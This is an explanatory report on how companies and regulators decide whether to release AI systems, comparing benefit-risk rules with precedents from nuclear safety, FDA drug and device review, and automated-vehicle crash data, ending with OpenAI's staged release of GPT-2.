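# Benefit-risk tests for releasing AI systems: how companies and governments have set a go or no-go bar

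## What a benefit-risk test for release has to decide

A benefit-risk test for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule that allows release only if the system's expected benefits justify its expected harms. The test applies when a company has a finished model and a plan for releasing it, perhaps as a public chatbot, a service for a few vetted customers, or a download of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Someone then has to approve the release, reject it, or approve it with conditions, which risk managers call a go/no-go decision.

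A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these frameworks don't compute a ratio of benefit to harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report only that some of them make "limited reference to cost-benefit considerations". They also doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits this task, because it handles high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms poorly. Decision-makers therefore mostly weigh benefits and harms in words. Setting out the arithmetic is still useful because it shows where two reasonable-sounding rules give opposite answers about the same model.

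### Expected harm and expected benefit

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all such outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of 10,000 units contributes 10 units, the same as a certain harm of 10. Expected benefit is calculated the same way for good outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period. On that definition, a model's risk changes with the computing resources behind it and the conditions of its deployment.

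For misuse, where a person uses the model to do damage, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates harm separately for each route of attack. It multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that the same route would cause without AI. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year without AI, with a 1% success rate and 10 units of harm per success, cause 100 units of harm. If a model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 1.5%, the total is 180 units, of which 80 are due to the model.

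An attack with several steps succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the steps. If an attack has five steps, raising the success rate of each from 50% to 60% raises the success rate of the whole attack from about 3% to nearly 8%. Uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it, can therefore look modest at each step and still more than double the expected harm.

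### Four rules for one decision

After estimating a model's expected benefit and harm, a decision-maker can choose among several rules. One rule allows release if the benefit-risk ratio, which is expected benefit divided by expected harm, reaches a set minimum. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators developed a rule of this kind. The regulators estimated from aviation how much benefit to society is needed to outweigh the risk of a single death, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit, and then applied the figure to shipping.

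Another rule subtracts harm from benefit and allows release if the result, the net benefit, is above zero. Net benefit is the standard measure in US regulatory analysis. In *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told analysts at federal agencies to look for the option with the largest net benefit.

A system that exceeds a harm ceiling fails the test, however large its benefits. A ceiling set as a limit on the probability and severity of harm is called a risk threshold. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

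The last rule compares a new system with what already exists. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art.

The table applies the rules to three hypothetical models to show how much the results differ. Its units are arbitrary, and it assumes that benefit and harm can be measured on one scale, which is especially hard to defend when the harms include catastrophes.

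| Model | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Ratio | Net benefit | Ratio of at least 8 | Harm of at most 50 | Net benefit above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 20 | 95 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 900 | pass | fail | pass |
| C | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | fail | pass | pass |

A minimum ratio of 8 lets through A and B, while a ceiling of 50 lets through A and C. All three have a positive net benefit. If a system already in use has an expected harm of 4, only C passes the comparison rule, though it offers the smallest benefit. If the company could release just one model, it would choose A for the highest ratio, B for the highest net benefit or C for the lowest harm.

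OMB warned analysts against treating the ratio as an indicator of net benefit, partly because the ratio depends on how they record benefits and harms. Suppose an analyst subtracts one of Model C's two units of harm from its benefit instead of counting it as harm. Benefit is now 9 and harm is 1, so the ratio rises from 5 to 9 and C passes, but its net benefit is still 8.

Harm ceilings have the opposite weakness. The ceiling of 50 blocks model B, even though its net benefit is several times that of the other two models combined. Koessler and colleagues answer part of this objection by distinguishing between setting a limit and applying it. Regulators often state that benefits cannot excuse a risk above the limit, but that guidance seems to concern applying the limit. Whoever sets the limit should take benefits into account, and can choose a looser one for an activity that society values more.

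A benefit-risk test also needs a way to weigh rare disasters. An expected harm of 100 could mean frequent small injuries or a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and a rule based only on expected value treats the two alike. Some regulators are stricter about the disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion, so the permitted probability falls ten-thousandfold when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold.

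Rules can also be combined, for example by setting a ceiling on risk and applying something like a cost-benefit test below it. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries set two limits in this way and require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

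### Which risk goes into the test

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk of a system before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, and the estimate of harm varies with which one the analyst measures. A release decision depends on residual risk, because the public uses the model with its safeguards on. A reliable estimate of that risk requires good evidence that the safeguards work.

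Absolute risk is the whole risk that a system poses, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other systems and tools. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison between two situations can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues caution that the increase in risk should be stated as an amount of harm, not as a percentage. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths is a much greater harm than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

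Switching from absolute to marginal risk can reverse a decision. Suppose that 97 of model B's 100 units of harm would happen anyway, because malicious users could turn to a rival model. B's marginal harm is then 3, so it no longer exceeds the ceiling of 50. To be consistent, the test must also count only marginal benefits. If the rival model also delivers most of B's benefits, B's benefit figure of 1,000 must be reduced too.

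Small additions of marginal risk can also add up. If ten developers each release a model that adds 4 units of harm, each model passes a limit of 5, but together they add 40. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues that it is most likely when the baseline includes the riskiest AI models already available, because each release then raises the baseline for the next. A baseline fixed at some past year avoids this, but the Forum objects that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

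Some risks have no obvious baseline. Cyberattacks happened before language models existed, so an analyst can look up how often they occurred and what they cost. No such record exists for an AI system escaping human control, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for that case in its procedure for measuring added risk.

### Why developers measure capability instead

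Few developers can estimate any of these risks well. Past incidents are scarce, and how a model might lead to harm is poorly understood. The relevant information is also split. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Developers can test a model's abilities with more confidence, so company policies have come to rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. These thresholds substitute for risk thresholds, which nobody can yet apply reliably.

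A model's ability is an imperfect substitute for risk because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and less often how likely that was. A threshold based only on what is possible may be too strict. It can also miss risks that never show up in performance tests, such as those to fundamental rights, a concern Ziosi and colleagues raise.

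Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and use both to work out the level of capability at which the risk would be too high without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its day-to-day decisions mainly on it. A system that crosses the threshold may still be released. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks typically include a further check at that point on whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough for release. The threshold therefore determines when to examine the remaining risk more closely. It reflects benefits only if someone considered them when choosing the level.

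### The choices behind every test

Any benefit-risk test for release has to specify whose benefits count, what baseline to measure against, which form of release is under review, who decides, and who carries the burden of proof. Each of these choices can change the decision even if the model stays the same.

A benefit-risk test has to set where, and over what period, benefits and harms count. OMB told agencies that in many circumstances their main analysis should focus on effects on US citizens and residents. AI developers sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can hit a target anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that harms may need to be counted worldwide. Counting domestic benefits against worldwide harms would make release harder to justify, and the reverse would make it easier. The period chosen also affects the result. A 12-month window fits a company's yearly planning,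 but it would miss the harm from a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop.

Some benefits are hard to measure. The maritime regulators used company revenue as a stand-in for benefit, but revenue would miss much of the value of a basic scientific advance. OMB asked analysts to describe effects without a price as specifically as possible and suggested a threshold analysis, which calculates how large the unpriced effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Model C has a measured benefit of 10 and needs 16 to reach a ratio of 8, so analysts would have to judge whether its unmeasured benefits could plausibly be worth another 6.

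A benefit-risk test has to state its baseline. Williams and colleagues list several possibilities: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Two companies that both report a "small marginal risk" may be using different baselines.

A test also has to be applied to a particular form of release. Anterola and colleagues assign an exposure value of 1 to public access through a programming interface, where the developer keeps the model. Restricted access has a value below 1, and open weights can have a value above 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If open release multiplied model A's harm by 12, the harm would be 60, and A would exceed the ceiling that it stayed within as a hosted service. Anterola and colleagues call their own multipliers illustrative and apply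 them only to harm, although a wider release would presumably also raise the benefit.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that AI companies are often left to decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to make this decision, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that fixes its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it gains a reason to produce low estimates. One partial fix is to split a risk scenario into steps and have a different assessor estimate each, so that no single person controls the final number.

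The burden of proof determines the decision when the evidence is weak. A decision-maker can release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous, withhold it unless someone shows it is safe, or take one of many positions in between. Suppose testers estimate that a model raises the success rate of some attack by 3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 8, and the limit is 5. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows for two readings of this result. The model passes if the average estimate has to be under the limit, but fails if the upper end of the range does.

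*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, expresses the burden of proof as a formula. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Release makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe, after testing, are no higher than 1 to L. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs evidence that brings those odds down to 1 to 100. How much testing that takes depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is. A test that finds no harmful behaviour needs a sample of at least 915 if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Only the smaller sample is well within existing practice.

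## Before language models: release tests for medicines, medical devices and automated vehicles

Regulators had to answer the same questions about other dangerous technologies long before language models existed. Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, made an early attempt to answer one of them with data in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the death rates of common activities with the benefits people got from them, to find out how much risk society accepts for a given benefit.

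### How much risk people accept

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit as money, either what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income. For electricity, he counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial and error, so he could infer from accident records what risks people accept. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

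The method treats any risk that people live with as one they have agreed to, which is doubtful if they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) commented on Starr's relationships and pointed to psychological surveys as another way to find out what people will accept. Psychologists took up that approach largely in response to Starr, according to The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog. They found that experts judge a risk mainly by the deaths and illness it causes, while most other people also care about whether they chose it, whether they can control it, how much they dread it, and whether those who bear it share in the benefits.

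The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, turned judgements of this kind into numerical limits. In 1986 a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear plant recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to secure a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

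The UK nuclear limits already mentioned are based on this scheme, which divides risk into an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a middle region where the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE expressed the limits as a person's annual chance of being killed, and set a higher upper limit for workers than for the public.

| Annual risk of death | What HSE used it for | HSE's point of comparison |
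|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | High-risk groups in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a new nuclear power station | A limit proposed at a later inquiry, into the Hinkley Point C plant |
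| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | The risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE based these figures on risks that people already ran. A risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that substantial groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, and HSE judged that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter. Starr reasoned similarly, but his gap between chosen and imposed risks was a hundred times wider.

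The region determines how much an operator has to prove. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident is possible, inspectors expect action on an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle region, they expect a case specific to the site, with more detail the higher the risk. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. A company must also count any risk it moves onto someone else. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that replaces one large tank of a hazardous substance with drums. People outside the site become safer, but the workers who handle the drums face more danger, and the company has to subtract that added risk from the benefit of the change.

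HSE later extended the scheme to all workplace risks. Risktec, a risk consultancy, describes the limits for workers and the public as generally accepted internationally for hazardous industries. Some practitioners object to the way industry uses them, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

A plant could meet limits on individual risk and still have a small chance of killing hundreds of people at once. HSE therefore took an accident causing 100 to 1,000 deaths as a reference point and compared it with other disasters that Britain guarded against. Safety improvements at the industrial complex on Canvey Island, near London, had reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required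 the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. In 1988 HSE concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 HSE thought it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors that limit would allow.

The calculations also left out things that engineers could not quantify well, such as human error. In 1988 HSE estimated the annual chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million, then allowed for the missing factors by saying the true figure lay between that and 1 in 100,000. Decades of engineering data supported even this rough correction. HSE did not claim that its numbers settled whether Britain should have nuclear power. It thought only public debate, representative institutions and the law could resolve trade-offs like that of a dam, where people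 nearby bear the risk while others further away enjoy much of the benefit.

### Medicines: a structured judgement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a benefit-risk test to every new drug. By law a drug must be safe and effective for the use described on its label. Since every drug can cause harm, the agency treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. The company must separately show that the drug is effective, with substantial evidence that normally comes from clinical trials.

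FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the agency's framework, a table that its reviewers fill in. Each of the first four rows has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons, so readers can distinguish the trial findings from the reviewers' interpretation. The last row brings the others together.

| Row | What reviewers consider | How it can affect the decision |
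|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How severe the disease is, how it progresses and whom it affects | A life-threatening disease can justify more serious side effects |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and which patients they fail | Good, safer alternatives reduce the risk that FDA will tolerate |
| Benefit | The size and certainty of the effect, and how much it matters to patients | A longer life counts for more than a small change in a laboratory measurement |
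| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors can prevent them | Warnings, monitoring or limits on who takes the drug can make approval possible |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the disease and the remaining uncertainty | FDA approves the drug, approves it with conditions or refuses it |

In the row on current treatments, FDA considers a new drug's marginal benefit and marginal risk relative to existing treatments, although the drug doesn't have to beat every one of them. A drug with serious side effects may be worth approving if it helps patients for whom nothing else works. FDA tolerates less risk when many safer treatments exist, or when healthy people would take the product to prevent a disease.

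How much uncertainty FDA accepts also depends on what patients would lose if the drug were withheld. The agency may accept smaller trials for a serious rare disease, since there are too few patients for large ones, but it would be unlikely to accept as much doubt about a drug for a minor condition with other treatments. Rare side effects may appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug, and FDA can require further studies then.

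FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks for the intended patients as a group. It will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good overall if doctors cannot tell who would benefit, even though some patients might accept the risk. If doctors can identify the patients who would benefit, the company can ask for approval for that group alone. FDA can also consider risks to people other than the intended patients. When it reviews opioid painkillers, for example, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among others who may get hold of them.

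### Why FDA rejected a formula

In 2009 the FDA began looking for a more consistent way to explain its decisions. Staff studied difficult past cases, interviewed the reviewers involved, and built its benefit-risk framework from their reasoning. In 2012 Congress required a structured framework by law but did not change the standard for approval.

Some of FDA's critics wanted it to give each benefit and risk a numerical weight, but it declined. Its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) argues that the weights would depend on many judgements that were "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complicated model would hide those judgements from anyone trying to understand the decision. FDA also thought numerical models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, whereas many of its own decisions come with conditions on how doctors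 use the drug.

FDA still asks companies for the size of each important benefit and risk, the difference from the comparison treatment and the statistical uncertainty, according to a report on the draft guidance by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency relies on judgement to combine these numbers. Two experts can agree on the facts about a drug and still disagree about whether its benefits are worth its risks, and the framework at least shows where they disagree. A consultant's evaluation found that the framework explained the agency's decisions well and recommended wider use, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*.

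Weighing a drug's benefits against its harms takes judgement, even when both can be calculated. Suppose that 10% of patients with a heart condition have a heart attack within five years, and that a drug reduces this to 6%. The risk falls by 4 percentage points, so doctors have to treat 25 patients to prevent one heart attack. This figure, 1 divided by the difference in risk, is called the number needed to treat. Suppose the drug also raises the share of patients with serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. One extra patient then has serious bleeding for every 100 treated, so the number needed to harm is 100.

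A hypothetical drug prevents four heart attacks and causes one serious bleed per 100 patients. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack. Multi-criteria decision analysis makes this judgement explicit by giving each outcome a weight. Analysts choose the outcomes that matter, score each treatment on each outcome, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results. If a heart attack has a weight of 1 and a bleed a weight of 2, the drug's net benefit is 4 minus 2, or 2 units per 100 patients. If a bleed has a weight of 5, the net benefit is minus 1. The break-even weight is 4, so anyone who considers a bleed less than four times as bad as a heart attack should favour the drug.

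FDA's objection applies to the choice of weight, which no trial can determine. But the calculation shows how much that choice matters. If nobody on a review panel would set the weight near 4, the panel can approve the drug without agreeing on an exact weight.

### Medical devices that contain AI

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, and it then has to pass a similar test. US law requires FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans might lead to faster treatment, but its harms would include missed strokes, and false alarms that take doctors away from other patients. A company can measure how often the program makes each error by running it on scans whose correct diagnosis is known.

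Most AI devices in the United States reach the market without a fresh weighing of this kind. Their makers use the 510(k) procedure, in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This comparison rule carries an earlier judgement about benefits and risks over to the new device, which saves work when the products are alike. But each new device can serve as the comparison for the next, so after several rounds a product may have little in common with the one whose benefits and risks FDA originally weighed.

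The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the phrase "benefit-risk ratio" but sets no minimum value for it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without making the ratio worse, and the remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence.

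Manufacturers usually organise that evidence according to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The company first decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then lists the ways the device could cause harm and estimates the probability and severity of each. It reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design, then by adding protective features, and last by warning users. If a remaining risk still doesn't meet the company's criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the company can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. Finally, the company evaluates the remaining risks as a whole, and it keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

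The standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. Benefits are considered late in the process, so a company can't use a large benefit to excuse a risk that it could easily have removed. A test that only compared total benefit with total harm would not prevent this.

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to assess in this way because a chatbot can respond to a patient in countless ways, while a program that detects strokes has only a few possible outputs. The chatbot's developer may also update the underlying model. FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices in November 2024 and about their use in mental health a year later. At the second meeting, the committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and how the benefits and risks would change if patients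 could use it without a doctor. By then, FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices containing AI, but no generative AI device for mental health.

Much of the regulators' work in this period was deciding which products count as medical devices. In April 2025 NHS England advised health services that software using generative AI to summarise a consultation was likely to be a medical device, while software that only transcribed it probably was not. In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, and said it would not enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation. Whether a product counts as a device also depends on the purpose its developer declares. A general chatbot may answer medical questions every day without undergoing a benefit-risk test, because its developer doesn't offer it as a medical product.

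### Automated vehicles: crashes prevented and crashes caused

Comparing benefits with harms is simpler for a driverless car because the main safety benefit and the main harm are both measured in crashes. The car prevents some crashes that a human driver would have had and causes others that a human would have avoided. Evaluators can subtract one from the other without deciding, as they might for a medicine, how many bleeds are as bad as one heart attack.

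In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister based its test on this comparison. It considered automated driving justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If the balance was positive, unavoidable risks were no reason to keep the vehicles off the road. But the commission put the protection of individuals ahead of calculations of overall benefit, and it held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

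A positive balance allows a company to release automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, or to wait until they are nearly perfect. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, used a model to compare releasing vehicles that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how quickly the vehicles would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in most scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

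In the model, delay leads to more deaths because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while the developer perfects its system, and because having vehicles on the road helps developers improve them. The second assumption can be challenged, because early crashes could turn the public against driverless cars. Adoption could then stall, and waiting might save more lives.

Even a successful early release could be hard to defend in public. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If vehicles that were 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths but still be involved in about 3,600. Each of those 3,600 deaths would have an identifiable victim and might lead to a lawsuit, but nobody could tell which 400 people had been saved.

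Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A car could pass the German test by being safer than the average driver. The British standard is stricter because it removes most of the advantage of being compared with a group that includes drunk, tired and distracted people.

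### What the crash data show

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo researchers. The 2024 comparison covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, and the 2025 one covered 56.7 million. Waymo publishes newer results on its website using the same method.

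Two other comparisons use different evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports on an analysis published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

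| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (2024) | 7.1 million | Crash rates from earlier research | 80% for crashes with an injury, 55% for police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All drivers in the area | 88% for property damage claims, 92% for injury claims |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% for property damage claims, 90% for injury claims |
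| IIHS | About 50 million | 222 billion human miles in the same cities | 68% for crashes that police would normally record, 81% for injury crashes |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | Local crash rates, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% for crashes with an injury, 94% for serious injury or death |

More recent figures are similar. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

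The uncertainty in these results depends mostly on the number of crashes, not the number of miles. Waymo's rates to March imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where its human benchmark predicts about 50. Treating the benchmark as exact, and each crash as an independent random event, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 99% for the reduction. The rates imply about 157 crashes with any injury, against a predicted 862, which gives a narrower interval of roughly 79% to 85%. The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes, and the same calculation gives about 60% to 76%.

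The calculation covers only chance, but the human baseline also contains errors. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises its injury benchmark, using an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage would still be about 73%, down from 82%. IIHS researchers instead filtered the automated-vehicle data. They reviewed 736 crashes involving vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that someone would probably have reported to police if a human had been driving.

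The results also vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though IIHS considered that sample too small to be reliable. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with an injury in San Francisco, which doesn't contradict the IIHS figure because the two cover different crashes and different periods. A single national percentage is therefore of little use to a city deciding whether to admit the vehicles.

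### Choosing the human to compare with

Critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road gives the software too much credit. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking, which might account for some of the benefit. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes the same objection to Tesla's figures for its human-supervised driver-assistance system. The insurance study largely resolves this objection for Waymo, since its advantage shrank by only 2 percentage points when the comparison was limited to the newest human-driven cars, which have modern safety features.

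The behaviour of the human driver is harder to adjust for. Waymo acknowledges that sober, attentive drivers would make a useful benchmark, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is unknown. For the same reason, regulators can't tell from crash rates alone whether a vehicle meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. They may have to use simulations, driving tests or a review of how the vehicle behaves in particular situations.

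Deaths are a different problem because they are so rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes among US human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. If the rate is 1.2, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. With one fatal crash, it would have to drive nearly 400 million. Waymo's fleet had driven fewer miles than that by June 2026, and its record includes at least one death. *Data*, a newspaper report on the company's robotaxis in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

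The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Quartz (2026) notes that the vehicles have driven only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the vehicles haven't yet driven enough miles to establish its size.

A positive balance can leave some people worse off. Someone hurt by a mistake that no human driver would have made has suffered a new harm, even if the city has fewer injuries overall. So far, people outside the vehicle seem to be among those who gain, since Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 84% fewer that injure cyclists. The reduction is smaller, at 48%, for rear-end crashes that cause injury.

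Crash rates are a common measure of road safety, but they leave out some effects that matter when deciding whether to allow driverless taxis. A robotaxi that blocks a junction without hitting anything does not appear in crash statistics. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that safety dashboards can understate unusual failures and traffic jams, Infobae reports. City officials also worry about drivers losing their jobs.

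### What made these tests workable

Each of these tests applies to a defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and group of patients, and a device manufacturer must state what its product is for. Waymo's figures apply to the cities and roads where it has driven. When the company had problems around freeway construction sites in May 2026, it paused its freeway service and continued elsewhere. A narrowly defined use limits the harms assessors have to consider and lets a regulator approve one use while refusing another.

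The tests also rely on evidence about what happens with and without the product. A drug trial provides this directly by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. For vehicles, even detailed crash reports are of limited use without the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS could calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its data did not disclose their mileage and US rules did not require them to. David Harkey, the institute's president, warned that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

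An outside body usually makes the decision, although the company produces much of the evidence. HSE, which licensed Britain's nuclear plants before the Office for Nuclear Regulation took over, could grant or refuse a licence without instructions from the industry. The FDA can reject a drug that its manufacturer considers safe. Vehicles in the United States are a partial exception, because manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. States decide whether driverless services may operate, so much of Waymo's safety evidence comes from vehicles that were already carrying passengers. This approach is defensible when crashes are frequent, limited in scale and quick to appear in the data, but it would offer little protection against a harm that might happen only once. That is a central difficulty for proposals made since 2023 to copy these methods for general-purpose AI models.

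## 2019 to 2024: from staged release to capability thresholds

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, had to decide whether to release a language model called GPT-2. It had no crash records or clinical trials to consult, since few people had ever used a program that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. Over the next nine months OpenAI weighed the model's uses against its possible misuses and published much of its reasoning. By 2024 leading developers had mostly replaced this approach with rules that require particular safeguards when a model has a particular dangerous ability.

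### GPT-2, released in four sizes

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could continue a user's opening sentence for a page or more, but getting a good sample took a few tries. It sometimes made basic mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it expected the technology to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition, but feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. AI labs usually published a paper, the code and the trained model together, but OpenAI published the paper and a version with 8% of the parameters, and withheld the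 full model, the training data and the training code.

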